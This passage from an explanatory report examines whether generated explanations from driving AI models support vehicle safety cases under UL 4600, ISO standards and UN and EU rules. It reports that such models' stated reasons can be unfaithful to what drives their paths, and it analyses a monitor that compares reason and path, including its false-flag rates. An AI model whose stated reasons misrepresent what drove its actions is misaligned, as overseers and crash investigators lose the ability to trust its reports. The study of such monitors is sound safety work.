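| Argument | An early forecast lets the car slow gently. If the forecast misses the lane change, emergency braking still prevents a collision down to a stated gap |
| Evidence | Forecast scores from ordinary traffic, braking tests on a track, near misses reported from cars in service |

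This example contains no generated rationale. To include one, the manufacturer would have to name a claim, such as "engineers can find out why the car missed a cut-in", and show that the rationale supports it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) also covers "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence for it. A defeater here would be that the model didn't use the reasons it gives to make its prediction.

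### What the standards cover

UL 4600, the main standard for the safety cases of self-driving vehicles, requires a design team to assemble its own safety argument. Each clause contains a requirement and a list of points for the team to consider. ANSI, which sells the standard, describes the lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying that nobody could design a vehicle from UL 4600 alone.

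According to ULSE, the body behind UL 4600, a fleet's safety case contains answers to thousands of questions about how functions such as prediction and braking respond. The answers include timing assumptions, test evidence and the remaining risk. For a lane-change predictor, the team would have to state how much warning it gives and how often it misses a lane change. Engineers can get both figures from test results, whether or not the model writes reasons.

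ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical example is a forecast of "keep lane" for a car that then changes lanes. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 21448 as insufficient on its own for cars at the higher levels of automation, and uses UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to fill the gap. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in safety-related vehicle systems. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from UL Solutions, which sells training in the standard, lists confidence in the tools used to develop a model among its topics.

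### The UN rules in 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and road trials to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) considers the absence of unreasonable risk too low a bar, because it means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall.

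The forum passed the same requirements under two treaties, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such arrangement. Under it, each country still has to bring the rules into its own law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

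The version for the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 members (at least 13) object.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety cases, company processes and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Much therefore depends on who reviews the safety case. In the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, Consumer Reports (2026) warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, notes that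 the assessor may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. Such an assessor could confirm that a manufacturer had cited a study of its explanations and still miss that the study measured only how plausible they were.

### Documenting, recording and justifying

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The 2022 rules show the difference between a duty to explain a system and a duty to build one that explains itself.

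In that text, the European Commission requires manufacturers to list every input the system senses and describe how each affects its behaviour. Engineers could do this for the 47 named variables in the Alcalá group's causal model. The inputs to a model like Alpamayo are mostly pixels, and a generated reason such as "slowing for the cyclist" describes one moment, not how the images affect the path in general. Experiments that blank the cameras or remove the car's past speed come closer to meeting the requirement.

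The car must also record 17 kinds of occurrence, including collisions and the start of emergency braking. Each entry includes the time, the position, the software version and the "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". A fixed code such as "obstacle ahead" or "sensor fault" would presumably be enough for the reason. The list covers only events involving the car itself and does not include forecasts that another car will change lanes.

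Finally, the approval authority checks that the manufacturer's argument for the car's safety is "understandable and logical" and that the car's functions match it. Similarly, a British proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) would have manufacturers explain how they apply the UN's careful-driver standard.

Four countries and a road-safety group have proposed an addition to the UN rules that would require a car to tell its user promptly why it abandoned a handover, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The software already has that reason, for example that the user did not respond in time, so a prewritten message would be enough.

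The EU's AI Act of 2024 leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law, so most of its duties for high-risk AI do not apply to them directly. The European Commission must still take those duties into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles. These duties include keeping logs and making a system transparent enough for its operators to interpret its output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, in areas such as credit and recruitment, but this right does not cover a car's manoeuvres.

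### How much prediction the law requires

The 2022 EU text requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards other road users, including vehicles that cut in. Its numerical limit for cut-ins, however, needs no forecast of intention. The car must avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane, the time to collision is at least

v/2β + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the braking (6 m/s² for a car with belted passengers), ρ the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and τ the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full strength. The duty applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

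Peng and colleagues' worked example for LC-LLM includes a car 13 m behind the target in the left lane, closing at 8.3 m/s. If this car is the ego vehicle and the target cuts in at that distance, the time to collision is 1.6 seconds. This is above the 0.94-second limit, so the ego vehicle must avoid the crash. Braking at about 3.2 m/s² from the moment of the cut-in would be enough if the target keeps its speed. With three more seconds of warning, the gap would have been 38 m, and braking at about 1 m/s² would be enough.

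The forecast makes the braking gentler and leaves more braking capacity in reserve for a tighter cut-in, with or without a stated reason.

### Four premises

The argument that explainable prediction makes a car safer has four premises: the forecast is accurate in use, the rationale reflects what produced the forecast, someone or something can act on it in time, and acting on it lowers risk.

Accuracy is the easiest premise to test. Every forecast proves right or wrong within four seconds, so a manufacturer could run the predictor in the background in ordinary cars and count its errors. The published scores are high, but at the rate lane changes occur in real driving, most of LC-LLM's alarms would probably be false.

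The evidence on faithfulness is mixed, and it comes from models that generate explanations of their own driving. Editing Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason changes its path somewhat, while the meaning of ORION's text has little effect on its driving. Nobody has published such a test for LC-LLM, and even a good average result would leave doubt about the explanation for any single forecast.

The planner can use the forecast and its probability directly and act within a fraction of a second, without a verbal explanation. People need the explanation in words, but on a motorway they usually don't have time to hear it.

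The best evidence that acting on a forecast lowers risk is the Alcalá group's braking simulation, in which the planner used the forecast but not the explanation. Needless braking also creates risk, especially when another car is close behind.

Without the premise about faithfulness, the other three still make a reasonable argument for prediction, but they don't support the rationale. Including the rationale has to be justified by some specific use.

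| Use | Accurate forecast | Faithful reason | Time to act | Acting lowers risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor comparing reason and path | Helps | Not needed | Needed, under a second | Needed |
| Message to the driver | Needed | Needed if the driver uses it to judge the system | Needed, several seconds | Needed |
| Developers sorting failures | Not needed | Helps | Not needed | Through later repairs |
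| Crash investigation | Not needed | Needed for the forecast in question | Not needed | Through later repairs |

### A monitor that compares reason and path

A monitor that compares a car's stated reason with its planned path works best if the two can go wrong independently. If the path always followed the stated reason, the two would always match, and the monitor would miss every error that began in the reason. Making a model's explanations more faithful could therefore make this kind of monitor less useful.

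A check on whether Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side would have flagged 84 of 155 scenes. Many of those flags were probably false, because the check ignored bends in the road. The car could not respond to each flag by stopping, because stopping on a motorway at every second nudge would be more dangerous than most of the errors the check was meant to catch.

Yu and colleagues' lane-aware monitor flagged seven of nine unsafe paths and 18 of 91 safe ones. Unsafe plans should be much rarer in ordinary driving than in that sample. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe, the monitor would flag about 78 of the 100 unsafe plans in every 100,000, along with nearly 19,800 safe ones, so about one flag in 255 would be right. Responding to flags would then be worthwhile only if the response to a correct flag prevented more than about 254 times the harm that a needless response caused. The sample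 had only nine unsafe paths, so the true rates could be quite different.

Because so many flags are false, the response to each one has to cause little disruption. The car could generate a second reason and path, which takes about a tenth of a second on fast hardware. If the text and path disagree about speed, the car could follow the more cautious one, braking when the text calls for a stop but the path continues. It should not simply change the path to match the text, because in Nguyen and colleagues' trials, a false statement that the road was clear led Alpamayo 1.5 to hit a pedestrian.

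When the disagreement is between left and right, neither choice is obviously more cautious. The car could slow slightly and check whether the next plan has the same problem, and save the scene for engineers either way.

### A message to the driver

A message about another car's likely lane change helps only if the forecast is accurate, the driver has enough time to react and the driver responds well. If the driver uses the reason given in the message to decide whether to believe the forecast, that reason also has to be faithful.

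User experiments give little support for this use in sudden situations, and a fully automated vehicle may have no driver to warn. The 2022 EU text requires only "adequate information" for occupants where this is needed for safe operation. A short warning without a reason could meet that requirement.

### Developers sorting failures

The case for readable reasons is strongest during development. In *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025) take the favourable view that people can often inspect or verify a model's intermediate steps, which makes the model easier to interpret and trust. They don't test whether the steps are faithful, but a developer can benefit from them without knowing that in advance.

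Suppose a test fleet has produced 10,000 recordings of sudden braking. Engineers can't watch them all, but they can search the model's explanations for "cyclist" or "road works" and find groups of similar cases within minutes. If an explanation is misleading, they lose only some time, because they can test it by deleting the cyclist from a recording, running the model again and seeing whether it still brakes.

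Engineers might skip the second step and wrongly treat the groups as diagnoses. To prevent this, they could test a random sample from each group. If deleting the named object changed the plan in 45 of 50 cases, the reason would be right for roughly 79% to 96% of the group. A manufacturer could put that figure in its safety case, where it would be better evidence than any rating of how good the explanations sound.

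Text searches also miss failures for which the model wrote no text, a particular risk with Alpamayo 2 Edge.

### Crash investigation

Investigators need the reason for one particular decision, and even a model whose reasons are usually faithful may have generated a false one for that decision. Suppose a car hits a stopped vehicle after its model generates the explanation "keeping speed because the road ahead is clear". The car may have detected the vehicle and still planned a path into it. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's internal processing contained clear signs of obstacles that its planned paths ran into. If that happened here, a manufacturer that relied on the explanation and improved the detector would not fix the fault in the planning.

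The text could also help investigators find the fault. If the car had generated "stopping for the vehicle ahead" but kept going, they would know that the text reflected the obstacle and would check the planner first. In both cases the written reason is useful as a lead, but investigators would be wrong to accept it as a finding.

To test the lead, they need to run the same software with the same inputs and random starting values, then change one thing at a time. In a UN paper from October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that when a single AI model does all the driving, its behaviour can be hard to reproduce and the root cause of an accident hard to find. Japan proposes to identify the issues first and then consider changes to the rules.

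The records that the 2022 EU text requires would not be enough for such a test. They show when emergency braking began, to within a second, but they don't include the camera data or the car's predictions of what nearby vehicles would do. A 2025 UN guidance document described in IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025) recommends giving authorised bodies access to all stored data in a machine-readable form, but this helps only if the car stored the data needed for the test.

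Text explanations take up little storage space. Ten 40-token explanations a second would amount to about 6 MB an hour, roughly the size of one uncompressed high-definition image. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the trade body for car-parts suppliers, objects that excessive data retention would raise storage costs and complicate vehicle design. A reasonable compromise would be to overwrite the camera images continuously and keep only the last 30 seconds before a crash. Without those images, there would be no way to check the model's explanation of the crash.

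### Assurance without stated reasons

Manufacturers can support most of a safety case without using the model's explanations. In scenario testing, they put the car through cut-ins, sudden braking and other situations, and measure what it does. The 2022 EU text allows simulation for situations that are hard to stage, but not as a substitute for the required physical tests. Scenario testing is limited because the car may meet a situation nobody thought to test.

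Driving experience alone takes too long to fill that gap. The EU text suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show this with 95% confidence, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death. If each drove ten hours a day, the roughly 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 would take about a year to reach that total. Any major software update would also raise doubts about whether the earlier hours still counted.

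Near misses provide evidence sooner. European Commission research listed by GlobalAutoRegs used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored how well two measures that come directly from the car's sensors tell crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

A calibrated probability tells a planner when to act on an uncertain forecast. If a needless slowdown costs C and failing to slow for a real lane change costs H, the car should slow when the probability of a lane change is above

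C/(C + H).

If H is 20 times C, the threshold is about 5%. The planner can apply this rule without an explanation of the forecast. But if the model was trained on balanced classes, engineers first have to correct its probabilities for how often lane changes occur in real traffic.

A rule-based safety envelope is a separate program that checks each of the planner's paths against simple formulas, such as a minimum gap, and brakes if the path violates them. Engineers can examine the whole program, which they cannot do with a network of billions of weights. The check works the same way whether the planner's stated reason is true, false or missing.

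An envelope still depends on accurate measurements. Cercola and colleagues' correction to Alpamayo 1.5's paths worked well when given a stopped vehicle's exact position, but not reliably when that position was estimated from the model's own image processing. The manufacturer would therefore need separate evidence that the car can locate other vehicles in the conditions its safety case covers.
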